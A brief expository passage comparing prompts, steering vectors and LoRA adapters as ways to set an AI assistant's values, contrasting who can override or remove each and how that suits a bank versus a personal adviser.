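The methods differ in who controls the value. Anyone in the conversation can type an instruction that competes with a prompt, but only the person or organisation running the model can remove a steering vector or unload a LoRA adapter. An adapter therefore suits a bank that wants to control its assistant's values. It suits a personal adviser less well, unless the provider lets the user switch it off.
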